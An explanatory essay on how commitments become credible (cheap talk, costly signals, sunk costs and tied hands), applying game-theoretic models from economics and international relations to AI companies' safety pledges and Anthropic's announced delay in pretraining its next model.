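# Hand-Tying, Sunk Costs and Audience Costs: How Commitments Become Credible, and What AI Safety Pledges Use

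## Why a promise alone is not believed

A promise is credible when other people have good reason to expect that its maker will still want to keep it when the time comes. Economists and scholars of international relations have studied how promises and threats become credible since the 1950s. Their ideas now apply to AI companies' pledges to hold back dangerous models. In the simplest such pledge, a company says it will withhold a model, however profitable, if the safeguards are not ready. Even if the company is sincere, outsiders have little reason to rely on the pledge.

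Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provided a real example on November 30, 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to tighten security and improve alignment, meaning the fit between a model's behaviour and human intentions and values. Amodei argued that six weeks is a lot because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, while CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports only that he said it *could*. The six-week delay has begun and costs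 the company something. Even if the stronger version is accurate, the extension is a promise to keep holding back a valuable product if the safeguards fall short, and that promise has cost nothing so far.

Companies usually make such promises in a safety framework, a published policy on how they will test advanced models for severe risks and what they will do if a model reaches set danger levels. Most frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but they differ in where they set the danger levels and how much they promise to do at each one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR listed twelve companies with a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of them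 gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still counted twelve developers in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, from the same month, OpenAI applied its framework and judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which the company requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic calls its own policy "a voluntary framework", although the European Union and California now attach legal duties to such documents.

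### What outsiders cannot see

Two companies could publish the promise about January word for word, even though one would give up a year's lead to avoid a disaster and the other would give up nothing. The second company publishes it because regulators, customers and job candidates like to hear it. Game theorists call the characteristic on which the companies differ their *type*, which here means how much a company will give up for safety. A company's type is private information, because the company knows it and outsiders have to guess.

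A *signal* is an observable statement or action from which outsiders infer something that the sender knows and they do not. The promise about January is a poor signal because both companies make it, so outsiders cannot use it to tell them apart. Theorists call this a pooling outcome. In a separating outcome, the two companies would send different signals. The careless company can copy the careful one here because the promise is *cheap talk*, a message that a sender can send or go back on without penalty.

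Cheap talk can inform people when both sides want the same thing. Someone who tells a friend which café to meet in, for example, has no motive to lie. Cheap talk stops being informative when the speaker gains from being believed even if the statement is false. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that the economist Thomas Schelling started from such a case in a 1956 article. A buyer tells a seller that her offer is the most she can pay. She would say so even if she could pay more, so the seller learns nothing.

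People who know Anthropic well disagree about its type. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety has declared that Anthropic is not a safe lab. Amodei also says that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. Reassigning that many people would be expensive, so it would be stronger evidence of the company's type than any statement about January, but most outsiders know of it only from another statement by the company.

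Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay. If investors reward a company for announcing a delay, a company that doesn't care about safety has a reason to announce one too, so the announcement reveals less about a company's motives. But one day's trading is weak evidence that investors reward delays. Unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption had circulated over the weekend, and may also have moved the price.

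### Why a sincere company might still break its word

Even if everyone could see that Anthropic cares about safety and that Amodei means what he wrote, the promise would still not be fully credible.

The company benefits from the promise in November, when regulators and customers hear it and think better of the company. By January it has already had much of that benefit, but keeping the promise still means not building a product while competitors build theirs. Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* when the choice that looked best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to act. The company's *temptation* is what it would then gain by breaking its promise, before counting any penalty. A listener who can foresee the temptation will discount the promise from the start, however honest the speaker is.

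A company can be tempted to break its promise out of concern for safety as well as greed. Amodei argues that Anthropic can pull other companies toward better safety practices, and can do so more effectively from the front of the field. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. A company that believes this could look at its position in January, see a rival pulling away, and conclude in good faith that more delay would make the world less safe. That reasoning might be right, but anyone who had relied on the promise would still lose the delay they were counting on.

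Companies have made many changes of this general kind to their safety frameworks. Between one version of its framework and the next, Meta changed the response to a "high" risk rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause. In the revisions that Zhu traced, three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Language models coded these changes and Zhu partly checked the coding, which cannot reveal motives. The same edit could come from a company that never meant its pledge, one whose incentives shifted, or one that learned something new about its safeguards.

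### Signals and commitments

The two doubts call for different remedies. Private information calls for a signal that a careless company would be unwilling to copy, usually a costly one. The standard account goes back to the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of schooling as a signal to employers. Time inconsistency calls for a *commitment*, a step that changes the sender's later incentives or options so that keeping the promise becomes the better choice.

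Schelling worked out the logic of commitment, which is counterintuitive because having fewer options makes a person stronger. A buyer who only says she cannot pay more will not persuade the seller. If she makes herself truly unable to pay more, the seller has to accept her price or lose the sale. Odysseus similarly had himself tied to the mast because he knew what he would want once he heard the Sirens, and he made himself unable to act on it.

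Schelling applied the idea to nuclear strategy. In 1954 the United States announced that it would answer even minor attacks on its allies with general nuclear war. Doing so would have invited America's own destruction, so an enemy could reasonably expect an American president to abandon the ally instead. Schelling advised leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". A government can do this by making retreat impossible, as with an automatic doomsday machine, or disastrous. The practice is much older than the theory. In the Peloponnesian Wars, Greek cities exchanged hostages to secure a peace, and a city that broke the agreement could expect the other side to kill the hostages it had given. Reiter thinks modern states mostly refuse to bind themselves like this because they want to keep a way out of the wrong war.

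The remedies would have different effects for Anthropic. The six-week delay could be a costly signal. It may persuade people that the company cares about safety in November, but it doesn't reduce the temptation in January. A commitment would have to bind the company in January. Anthropic could, for instance, sign a contract that let an outside auditor decide whether training may start. If the penalty for ignoring the auditor were large enough, outsiders could stop worrying about the company's type, since even a careless company would wait.

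Many real steps do some of both. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits the political scientist James Fearon with separating the mechanisms as "sinking costs" and "tying hands", and points out that a single act can combine them. For example, a state that mobilises its army spends money immediately and also improves its chances in the war it is threatening, which makes fighting more attractive later.

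### Threats and promises of restraint

Most of Schelling's examples are threats, while an AI safety pledge is a promise of restraint. The theory covers both. A speaker making a threat has to show *resolve* by convincing the other side that it will do something painful to itself if they cross a line. When the speaker promises restraint, it has to *reassure* the listener that it will pass up something attractive.

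Threats and promises also burden their makers at different times. If the Soviet Union believed the American threat and stayed put, the United States never had to carry it out and gave up little. But a promise of restraint has to be kept even after everyone has believed it. If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready in January, the company has to accept a delay to keep its promise, whether or not anyone doubted it.

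A failure to carry out a threat is also hard to hide, because others can see that the ally has fallen and no retaliation has come. Pretraining, by contrast, happens inside a company's own computing systems, and the test Amodei set for January is whether the company itself is satisfied. If training starts on schedule, outsiders will not easily know whether the safeguards were ready or the company lowered its standards.

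Evidence of resolve can even undermine reassurance. Amodei writes in the same essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This signals resolve to a rival, but someone hoping for a long delay in January will read it as a sign of how strong the temptation is to cut that delay short.

### Institutions that bind weakly and still inform

Martin's model of promises, written about states joining international institutions, includes both doubts. In outline, state A decides whether to join an institution, state B decides whether to cooperate with A, and A then cooperates in return or reneges. In the AI case, A is a company, B is a government deciding whether to trust the company and hold off on stricter rules, and the institution is a scheme of safety pledges with some penalty for breach.

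If B withholds trust, both get zero. If B trusts A and A keeps its word, a reliable A gets *b*ᵣ and an unreliable A gets the smaller amount *b*ᵤ. If A breaks its word, it gets *a*, which is larger than either, minus a penalty *c* if it has joined the institution. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 10, *b*ᵣ is 7 and *b*ᵤ is 3. Without a penalty, even a reliable A breaks its word, because it gets 10 instead of 7. Martin assumes this time inconsistency. The temptation, or the gain from breaking its word, is 3 for a reliable A and 7 for an unreliable one.

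If the penalty is 5, breaking the promise yields 5, so the reliable company keeps its word and the unreliable one does not. A penalty above 7 would bind both. Martin calls the commitment with a penalty of 5 weak, because it binds some members but not others. She thinks weak commitments are the norm, and cites research finding that military allies abandon their obligations in about a quarter of wars.

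If joining is free, a weak institution tells B nothing. The unreliable company joins as well, collects B's trust and then cheats. B has to fall back on its prior estimate *p* that the company is reliable. If B gains *b*_B from a promise kept and loses *d* from a promise broken, trusting the company pays only when

*p* > *d* / (*b*_B + *d*).

With a gain of 4 and a loss of 6, B needs to be more than 60% sure.

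An entry cost *z*, which a company pays on joining and never gets back, can change this. At a cost of 6, the reliable company still comes out ahead by 1, while the unreliable one would end up at minus 1 and stays away. Joining now separates the types. The entry cost has to fall in the range

*a* − *c* < *z* < *b*ᵣ,

which here means between 5 and 7. Below 5 the unreliable company can afford to bluff, and above 7 nobody joins. The weak penalty is essential to this result. Take it away and both types would break their promises for the same 10, so no entry cost could tell them apart.

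The evidence Martin collects is suggestive and somewhat mixed. UN peacekeepers carry light arms and could not stop a determined army, but a government that admits them lets foreign troops watch what it does. In a study of 64 civil-war cases, she and Page Fortna found that which governments accept peacekeepers largely fits the signaling account, although they had to use stand-ins, such as the length of the war, to measure how much a government values peace. Research on an International Monetary Fund rule about currency practices found that signing it sorted countries but hardly constrained them. Investment treaties look more like commitment than signaling, because foreign investment responded to treaties that both sides had ratified but not to those they had merely signed.

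Martin's model also predicts that an institution with no entry cost will attract many members and that many of them will renege. Twenty companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in 2024. That fits the prediction of many members, though a list of signatories is far from a test of it. A government would also struggle to set a useful entry cost for AI developers, because the right level depends on what the companies stand to gain by keeping and by breaking their promises, and they know that much better than the government does.

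## Sunk costs, paid whether or not the promise is kept

The entry cost in Martin's model is a sunk cost, because a company loses it whether it later keeps its word or cheats. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, used an example about job applicants to explain how such a loss can make someone easier to believe.

### Schooling that teaches nothing

An employer is hiring from two groups of workers. A worker in Group I produces 1 unit of value and a worker in Group II produces 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart until some time after hiring them. Asking the workers would not help, because everyone would claim to be in Group II.

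In this example, schooling adds nothing to what a worker produces. Getting *y* units of it costs a Group I worker *y*, counting time and effort as well as money, and costs a Group II worker *y*/2. Suppose the employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else. Stopping partway to *y*\* or going past it adds cost without raising the wage, so each worker chooses between no schooling and exactly *y*\*.

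A Group I worker who gets the schooling ends up with 2 − *y*\*, and will skip it if that is less than 1. A Group II worker ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, and will get it if that is more than 1. Both conditions hold when

1 < *y*\* < 2.

If the employer requires 1.5 units, a Group I worker would net only 0.5 by enrolling and so doesn't, while a Group II worker would net 1.25 and does. If the employer requires 0.8 units, the Group I worker would net 1.2 and enrol too. If it requires 2.2 units, even a Group II worker would net only 0.9, so nobody would enrol. With any requirement between 1 and 2, the employer finds after hiring that the graduates produce 2 and the rest produce 1, so it has no reason to change the rule.

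The schooling separates the workers because it costs them different amounts. A high cost alone wouldn't separate them. Suppose half the workers are in each group, and the employer pays 1.5, the average product, to anyone with 0.4 units of schooling and 1 to anyone without. Everyone comes out ahead by enrolling, so everyone enrols and the employer learns nothing about who is more productive. The requirement can still last indefinitely, because no one applies without the schooling and the employer never finds out that it is wrong about such applicants.

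Even a signal that works can be wasteful. A requirement of 1.9 units sorts workers no better than one of 1.1, but it costs Group II more. If the groups are the same size, both would be better off without signaling, because everyone would earn 1.5. Group II gains from signaling only if it is a small enough share of the workforce. If it makes up a fifth, its members would earn 1.2 without signaling and can net 1.45 with a requirement of 1.1.

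### Burning money

Spence points out that if schooling cost both groups the same, the employer could never learn anything from it. In his example, both groups also gain the same amount, 1, when the employer takes them for Group II. If the gains differ, an equal cost can still separate the groups. Economists call this *burning money*, because destroying cash in public would work just as well.

In the doctoral thesis *Rationalist Causes of War*, Quek (2013) built a simple game that works this way. A sender threatens to fight over a prize unless the receiver stays out. The receiver doesn't know whether the sender is resolved, and will carry out the threat, or unresolved, and won't. The sender can choose to give up 2 points when making the threat. Before any such deduction, a resolved sender gets 10 points if the receiver stays out and 4 if the receiver confronts it, while an unresolved sender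 gets 3 if the receiver stays out and 2 if confronted.

A resolved sender therefore gains 6 points by scaring the receiver off, while an unresolved sender gains only 1. Any payment between 1 and 6 points is worth making only for the resolved sender. When the payment is 2, an unresolved sender gets at most 1 point from the costly threat and at least 2 from the free one, so it should never pay.

Martin's entry cost follows the same logic. Both companies would pay the same 6, but trust is worth 7 to the reliable company and 5 to the unreliable one. Burning money fails as a signal if the insincere sender has more to gain from being trusted than the sincere one, as a swindler might. The swindler would then match any payment an honest person was willing to make.

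### What the payment leaves unchanged

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) adapted these ideas to relations between states. Under Fearon's definition, as given in Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), a state sends a sunk-cost signal when it takes a step that is expensive from the start but doesn't change the value of fighting compared with giving in.

Because a sunk cost is paid whether or not the promise is kept, it does not reduce the incentive to break the promise. With no penalty for breach, the reliable company in Martin's model gets 10 by breaking its promise and 7 by keeping it. An entry cost of 6 lowers those payoffs to 4 and 1, so the company still gains 3 by breaking its promise. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, similarly argues that by the last chance for peace in a crisis, sunk costs "cannot affect the decision to attack",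 so they can inform an opponent but cannot commit the sender.

Information is sometimes enough to make a commitment credible. If a state would rather fight than lose a province, its opponent only has to learn that. Similarly, if a company is cautious enough to hold back a dangerous model without the threat of a penalty, others only have to learn that it is. But a sunk cost can't do much for a company that means well and will still be tempted to break its promise.

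This kind of sunk cost has little to do with the *sunk cost fallacy*, the mistake of persisting with a failing project because of what one has already put into it. A sender in a signaling model ignores the money it has already spent, but observers draw conclusions from its willingness to spend it.

If people reliably fell for the sunk cost fallacy, though, paying up front would bind them as well as inform others, but the evidence that they do is uneven. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports that the tendency is well documented in surveys but that evidence from actual behaviour is limited and inconsistent. Hong and Zhao (2015), in *Sunk Cost as a Self-Disciplining Device*, suggest that the tendency may be useful, because someone who expects to invest too little later can take a costly step now to influence their future self. In experiments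 with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that decision makers earned rewards precisely when they took sunk costs into account. If other people reward persistence, an earlier payment can change what the sender will want to do later, but the sender's incentive to persist then comes from the reward rather than from the payment itself.

### Useful spending and rich senders

Organisations benefit from most of what they spend money on, which makes the spending harder to interpret. Spence noticed that if schooling is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. Suppose the 1.5 units of schooling in his example also gave every graduate 0.7 worth of enjoyment. The net cost to a Group I worker would fall to 0.8, less than the 1 they gain in wages, so they would enrol along with everyone else. An observer should therefore subtract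 from the spending any benefit an insincere sender would have got from it anyway.

Pure sunk costs are rare in international politics. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, Altman and Quek (2024) reviewed the examples in the mainstream literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. They think states would rather spend the money on improving their chances in a war or paying some of its costs in advance. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation that formally models such choices, treats mobilization as a hedge that still has value if deterrence fails. That gives states a good reason to prefer useful spending, but it also means a state might mobilize without wanting to signal anything.

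A sunk cost may also fail to show resolve if the sender is rich. In Quek's game, the payment of 2 points deters unresolved senders because they have only 1 point to gain. If a sender were so rich that losing those 2 points felt like losing half a point, it would pay even if it had no intention of fighting. The payment has to be large compared with what an insincere sender stands to gain, and an observer who doesn't know how rich the sender is may struggle to tell whether it is large enough. Slantchev reports that, for much the same reason, Fearon had dismissed the financial cost of mobilising an army as too small to worry leaders in a crisis.

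Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a credible signal must be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, but not necessarily to an honest one. He adds that signals of peaceful intentions usually do cost honest senders something, because restraint leaves them more vulnerable. Some honest senders will therefore not send the signal, so its absence is weak evidence of bad intentions.

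### Mobilization

Mobilising troops is Fearon's own example of a sunk cost, even though it also ties a state's hands by improving its chances in a war. Slantchev built a model that includes both effects. In a simplified version, a challenger has spent *m* on its forces and must decide whether to attack or back down. It values the disputed territory at *v*, would lose *c* in the fighting, and wins with probability *p*. It attacks if

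*pv* − *c* − *m* ≥ −*m*.

The money already spent, which is the sunk part of mobilization, appears on both sides and cancels out, so it has no effect on the decision. But *p* increases with *m*, so the challenger that has mobilized more is also more willing to fight.

Numbers from one of Slantchev's examples show the size of this effect. The defender has spent 0.07 on its forces, and fighting would cost the challenger 0.35. Suppose the challenger values the territory at 0.5. If it also spends 0.07, it has about an even chance of winning, so attacking is worth about 0.25, less than the cost of fighting, and it would back down. If it spends 0.33, its chance rises to about 82% and attacking is worth about 0.41, more than the cost of fighting, so buying the stronger army has tied its hands by making it willing to go through with the attack.

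Combining the two mechanisms means that leaders sometimes bluff in Slantchev's model, whereas they never bluff with either kind of signal in Fearon's models, which keep the mechanisms apart. Mobilization is expensive even for a resolved state, which limits how much it will spend to stand out, and a less resolved state may be able to afford the same amount. In the example, the challenger's value for the territory is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Challengers that value it below 0.33 give up. All the others spend 0.33, although those between 0.33 and about 0.42 would back down if the defender resisted.

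Once the challenger has mobilised, there is a 13% chance that it is bluffing. The defender gives in anyway, because the chance that it faces a real fight has risen from 58% to 87% and the challenger's larger army has made that fight less attractive. The defender could have deterred every bluffer by spending about 0.28 on its own forces at the start, four times what it did spend, but that would have cost more than it was worth.

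In a second example, fighting costs the challenger only 0.01, and the defender starts by spending 0.25. A challenger that values the territory below 0.36 now does not mobilise, and one that values it above 0.55 spends enough to make the defender concede. Those in between go to war, because they care enough to fight but not enough to pay for an army that would make the defender concede. The overall chance of war is 19%.

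The in-between challengers each spend a different amount, so the defender can work out exactly how much the territory is worth to each of them and knows that resisting means war. It resists anyway, so the signal doesn't prevent war even though it is fully informative.

### Do receivers draw the inference?

The theory depends on observers asking who would have been willing to pay. Quek tested whether they do by having people play the threat game for money. The thesis reports one version with 339 American adults online and another with 64 MIT students in a laboratory. The game randomly assigned senders to be resolved or unresolved. A receiver who stayed out always earned 6 points, while one who confronted the sender earned 10 if the sender was unresolved and 2 if it was resolved. If the sender was equally likely to be either, the two choices earned the same on average, so any information in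 the payment should have determined which one the receiver chose.

The senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts, with resolved ones more likely to pay. Contrary to the theory, Quek detected no significant effect of the payment on the receivers. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), which covers three experiments, Quek reported that receivers did not yield as senders expected.

This is a serious problem for the theory, since the players had advantages that real governments lack. They received written rules, answered test questions about them, and had no other signals to interpret. The receiver's task may be harder than the sender's, because a sender only has to compare its own payoffs, while a receiver has to work out that paying would make no sense for an unresolved sender.

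Other experiments give more support to costly signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and the public, and found that sunk costs raised both groups' assessments of a leader's resolve. But it is easier to rate someone as resolved in a survey than to give up a chance at a bigger payoff because you believe they are resolved. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found almost the reverse of Quek's result. Recipients more often trusted promises that had taken more effort to send, but their senders were not significantly more trustworthy.

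Reich, a political scientist at Yale, argues in *Dynamic Screening* that resolved states won't bother with costly signals, so other states will read such signals as a sign of hesitation. If he is right, a government may have good reason to ignore an expensive gesture. But his argument can't justify how the receivers behaved in Quek's game, because an unresolved sender there was certain to lose by paying.

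## Tied hands, a cost paid only for breaking the promise

A sunk cost can reveal what a promiser is like, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to break the promise. A sender who *ties its hands* offsets that temptation by arranging to lose something if it breaks its word. Fearon's definition, as Quek quotes it, was written for threats and covers an action that "increases the costs of backing down" if someone challenges the sender but leaves the sender no worse off if nobody does.

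Quek traces the idea to a 1976 article in which Spence described "contingent contracts", whose value to a seller depends on what the buyer later learns about the product. A warranty is one example. A company that offers ten years of free repairs on its washing machines pays nothing on the day of the sale. The offer will cost it little if the machines are reliable, but a lot if they often break.

### Fearon's game

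Fearon compared sunk costs and tied hands in a simple game. A defender holds something that a challenger wants, such as a province. The game has four steps, which Quek sets out in an appendix:

1. Each side learns how much the province is worth to it, but not how much it is worth to the other side. Both know the odds and costs of a war.
2. The defender chooses the size of its signal, *m*, which can be zero. The challenger sees this choice.
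3. The challenger decides whether to challenge. If it stays out, the defender keeps the province and the game ends.
4. If the challenger goes ahead, the defender either fights or gives up the province. In a war, the defender wins with probability *p* and pays a cost *c*.

The two kinds of signal differ only in when the defender loses *m*. If the province is worth *v* to the defender, its payoffs are:

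| What happens | Sunk payment of *m* | Tied hands, with a penalty of *m* |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger stays out | *v* − *m* | *v* |
| The challenger attacks and the defender fights | *pv* − *c* − *m* | *pv* − *c* |
| The challenger attacks and the defender backs down | −*m* | −*m* |

A sunk cost appears in every row, so it cancels out of the defender's last decision, as it did in Slantchev's model of mobilization. The defender then fights if *pv* − *c* is at least zero. With tied hands, the penalty *m* appears only in the row for backing down, so the defender fights if *pv* − *c* is at least −*m*. A large enough penalty can therefore make a defender fight when it would otherwise back down.

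*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version with only two types of defender, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. In its numerical examples, with every amount multiplied by 100, the province is worth 300 to a resolved defender and 80 to an unresolved one. War subtracts 150 from the defender's payoff, and the defender wins 60% of the time. So fighting is worth 30 to the resolved defender and −102 to the unresolved one. Backing down without a penalty is worth 0, so the unresolved defender will fight only if the penalty for backing down is at least 102.

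### No bluffing, better payoffs and more war

In the equilibrium of Fearon's game, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Those who have incurred a cost, or exposed themselves to one, always respond to a challenge.

The two-type example shows why. The challenger wins 40% of wars and a war costs it 40, so a challenger that values the province at more than 100 will attack even if the defender is certain to fight. Suppose the value it places on the province is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 250. Then the certainty of a fight would deter 40% of challengers, and the other 60% would still attack.

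If an unresolved defender passed for a resolved one, 40% of challengers would stay out. The defender values the province at 80, so its average gain would be 32. If resolved defenders burn 32, copying them gains it nothing. If they instead tie their hands with a penalty of 60 for backing down, a copier still gains 32 on average. But it has to back down against the other 60% of challengers and loses 36 on average, so copying leaves it 4 worse off. Either way, only defenders that will fight send the signal.

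Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands. In the example, a resolved defender that burns money loses 32 every time. One that ties its hands fights when a challenger attacks, so it never incurs the penalty of 60. The penalty has to be larger than the amount burned, at least about 53 here, because an unresolved defender that copies the commitment would incur it only some of the time.

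The drawback is a higher risk of war. The two signals lead to war equally often in the earlier example, but that changes if the challenger is less keen. In another example from Sawada and colleagues, the challenger's value can be anything from 0 to 150, so two thirds of challengers would stay out if they were sure of a fight. An unresolved defender then gains by accepting a penalty above 102. It keeps the province two thirds of the time and has to fight a war it would rather have avoided one third of the time, for an average gain of 19.

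This defender will fight because the penalty has locked it in. If half of all defenders are resolved, the chance of war is one in three. With sunk costs it would be one in six, because unresolved defenders would give up the province instead of fighting. The danger of lock-in gives governments a reason to avoid tying their hands, even though tying them leaves them better off on average.

Fearon thought his results might explain why many crises look like contests in creating audience costs. But the advantage of tied hands depends on sunk costs being useful only as a signal. In the *Signaling or Safeguarding* model, mobilization can be better than tying hands because it is also useful in a war.

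The absence of bluffing puzzled Fearon because the reasoning behind it seems sound but does not seem to hold in every real crisis.

### How large a penalty a promise needs

A promise of restraint leads to a simpler decision than a crisis does, because the promiser only has to choose between keeping it and breaking it. Call the temptation *g* and the penalty *a* (a letter that meant something else in Martin's model). Breaking the promise gains the promiser *g* and costs it *a*, so the promise holds when

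*a* ≥ *g*.

Suppose two AI companies have promised to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready. Releasing it early would be worth 60 to a cautious company and 150 to an eager one. The table shows what each would gain by breaking its promise rather than keeping it.

| Cost attached to the promise | Cautious company | Eager company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 150 |
| Sunk payment of 40 | 60 | 150 |
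| Penalty of 40 | 20 | 110 |
| Penalty of 100 | −40 | 50 |

A penalty of 100 binds only the cautious company, and a penalty of 40 binds neither. A sunk payment of 40 changes neither company's choice.

The penalty of 100 is a weak commitment in Martin's sense, so outsiders still need to know which company they are dealing with. Only a penalty of 150 or more would bind both companies.

A company's decision depends on the penalty it *expects*. If there is only an even chance that anyone will notice the breach and punish it, a penalty of 100 counts as 50, and even the cautious company will break its promise. How reliably the public punishes broken promises is an empirical question.

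The temptation can also change after the company makes its promise. A company that stood to gain 60 from breaking it at signing might stand to gain 120 by the time the model is finished, if a rival has nearly caught up. A penalty of 200 would still deter the company, but it could also make the company hold the model back after learning that the safeguards were unnecessary, or that its pause was about to hand the lead to a more reckless developer.

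A promise of restraint has to be kept even when everyone believes it, whereas a successful threat never has to be carried out. Keeping its promise would cost the eager company 150, so it would agree to a penalty of 200 for breaking it only if being trusted was worth more than 150 to it. Fearon's finding that tying hands works better on average may therefore not apply to safety pledges.

### When the largest available penalty is too small

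In Fearon's game the defender can choose a penalty of any size. But as Sawada and colleagues point out, there is rather little evidence that real audience costs are usually large enough to commit a leader, so they study what happens when the penalty is capped.

In the example with the less keen challengers, if no penalty can exceed 60, the penalty is too small to make an unresolved defender fight, because the defender would rather lose 60 than fight a war worth −102. It is also too small to deter all bluffing. If half of all defenders are resolved, all the resolved ones tie their hands, and so do about 22% of the unresolved ones, who then back down if a challenger attacks.

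A challenger that sees the signal therefore puts the chance of a real fight at about 82%. Challengers who value the province at between about 64 and 100 would leave the defender alone if they were sure it would fight, but they attack because it might be bluffing. Most of these attacks lead to a war that neither side wanted. The overall chance of war is 29%, compared with 17% if defenders signal with sunk payments.

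This suggests that leaders may bluff when no available penalty is large enough to deter them, which would be one answer to Fearon's puzzle. Slightly larger penalties don't always reduce bluffing. If more than about 82% of defenders are resolved, every unresolved one ties its hands too. Raising the limit from 40 to 60 then changes nobody's behaviour, but a bluffer who has to back down loses 20 more.

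### Fixing the signal in advance

Sawada and colleagues propose that a government in this position go back to burning money, but commit to a rule for doing so before it learns how much it cares about the province. The rule specifies how much the government will spend if the government turns out to be resolved, and how much if it turns out not to be. The government remains free to fight or back down.

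Without such a rule, a resolved defender in the example has to burn about 53 to stop an unresolved one from copying it. With the rule, the unresolved defender has no choice about which signal to send, so it can't copy. The signal then only has to be visible, and the smallest available payment, 10 in this example, is enough. If half of all defenders are resolved, the options compare as follows:

| Signal | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war |
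|---|---|---|
| Penalty of at most 60 | 73 | 29% |
| Sunk payment, chosen freely | 78 | 17% |
| Sunk payment, under a rule fixed in advance | 100 | 17% |
| Penalty of 102 or more | 115 | 33% |

A large penalty is still best for the defender, although it makes war most likely. When only small penalties are available, the rule raises the defender's payoff and makes war less likely. Sawada and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that this holds whatever the probability that the defender is resolved.

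The rule can also produce what they call a *reversal of meaning*. The two types only have to act differently, so the government can save money by assigning the payment to whichever type is less likely. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it will be resolved. A payment of 10 then has an expected cost of 8 if the resolved type makes it, but only 2 if the unresolved type does. Under the cheaper rule, spending money reveals weakness and doing nothing reveals resolve, the opposite of what happens in Spence's and Fearon's models. The meaning reverses when the chance of being resolved passes one half.

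A smoke alarm that chirps when its battery is low works in much the same way. The battery is usually fine, so it makes sense for silence to mean that it is, but silence is reassuring only if the alarm reliably chirps when the battery is low. Unlike an alarm, an unresolved government has a motive to stay silent, because it would have to pay 10 to announce that it will back down. If it could skip the payment, it would, and then doing nothing would no longer be evidence of resolve.

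The proposal therefore depends on the government being unable to escape its own rule. Sawada and colleagues suggest using laws or automated systems, and point to the American DEFCON scale, which links levels of threat to prearranged military steps. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Russians would know immediately if the United States lowered its state of alert. But officials decide which DEFCON level applies, so they still choose which signal to send. A binding rule would also need an honest measure of how much the government cares, which an unresolved government wants to hide. Sawada and colleagues leave to later research the case of a government that can sometimes override its rule.

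### Alliance treaties and nuclear weapons abroad

A nuclear power can signal its commitment to protect a friendly country in either of Fearon's ways. It can sign a public defence treaty, which costs little at first, but its reputation suffers if it fails to help when the country is attacked. Or it can station nuclear weapons in the country, which is expensive from the start. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) tested which of these deters attacks.

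Nuclear weapons stationed abroad are closer to a pure sunk cost than mobilised troops are. Quek notes that they are unlikely to change the outcome of a nuclear war, because their owner can also strike from far away. They are still not a pure sunk cost, because the owner has to keep paying to guard and maintain them.

In *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser describe using declassified documents and other historical sources to find every publicly known case of a country stationing nuclear weapons abroad between 1945 and 2000. They found 23 deployments, by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Using data from 1950 to 2000, they tested whether the host countries suffered fewer attacks than other countries, and whether having a nuclear-armed ally made a difference.

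Hosting foreign nuclear weapons had no detectable effect on whether a country was attacked. Many hosts were never attacked, but neither were many countries without foreign weapons. Having a nuclear-armed ally, however, was one of the best protections against attack, and far more effective than having an ally without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Sechser conclude that words "are as good as deeds" in this case.

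This fits the theory, which favours tied hands, but the comparison is not clean. An ordinary defence treaty also puts a state's reputation at stake, so hand-tying alone probably doesn't explain why nuclear alliances do so much better. Attackers may be more afraid of a nuclear power. The test also mostly shows whether weapons add anything to a treaty, and they can add little if the treaty has already convinced potential attackers. With only 23 deployments, a modest effect would be easy to miss.

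Governments also don't choose host countries at random. *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (2013) identifies protecting allies and projecting power as the two main reasons for stationing nuclear weapons abroad. If the weapons went to the allies in most danger, they could have prevented some attacks even if the hosts were no safer than other countries.

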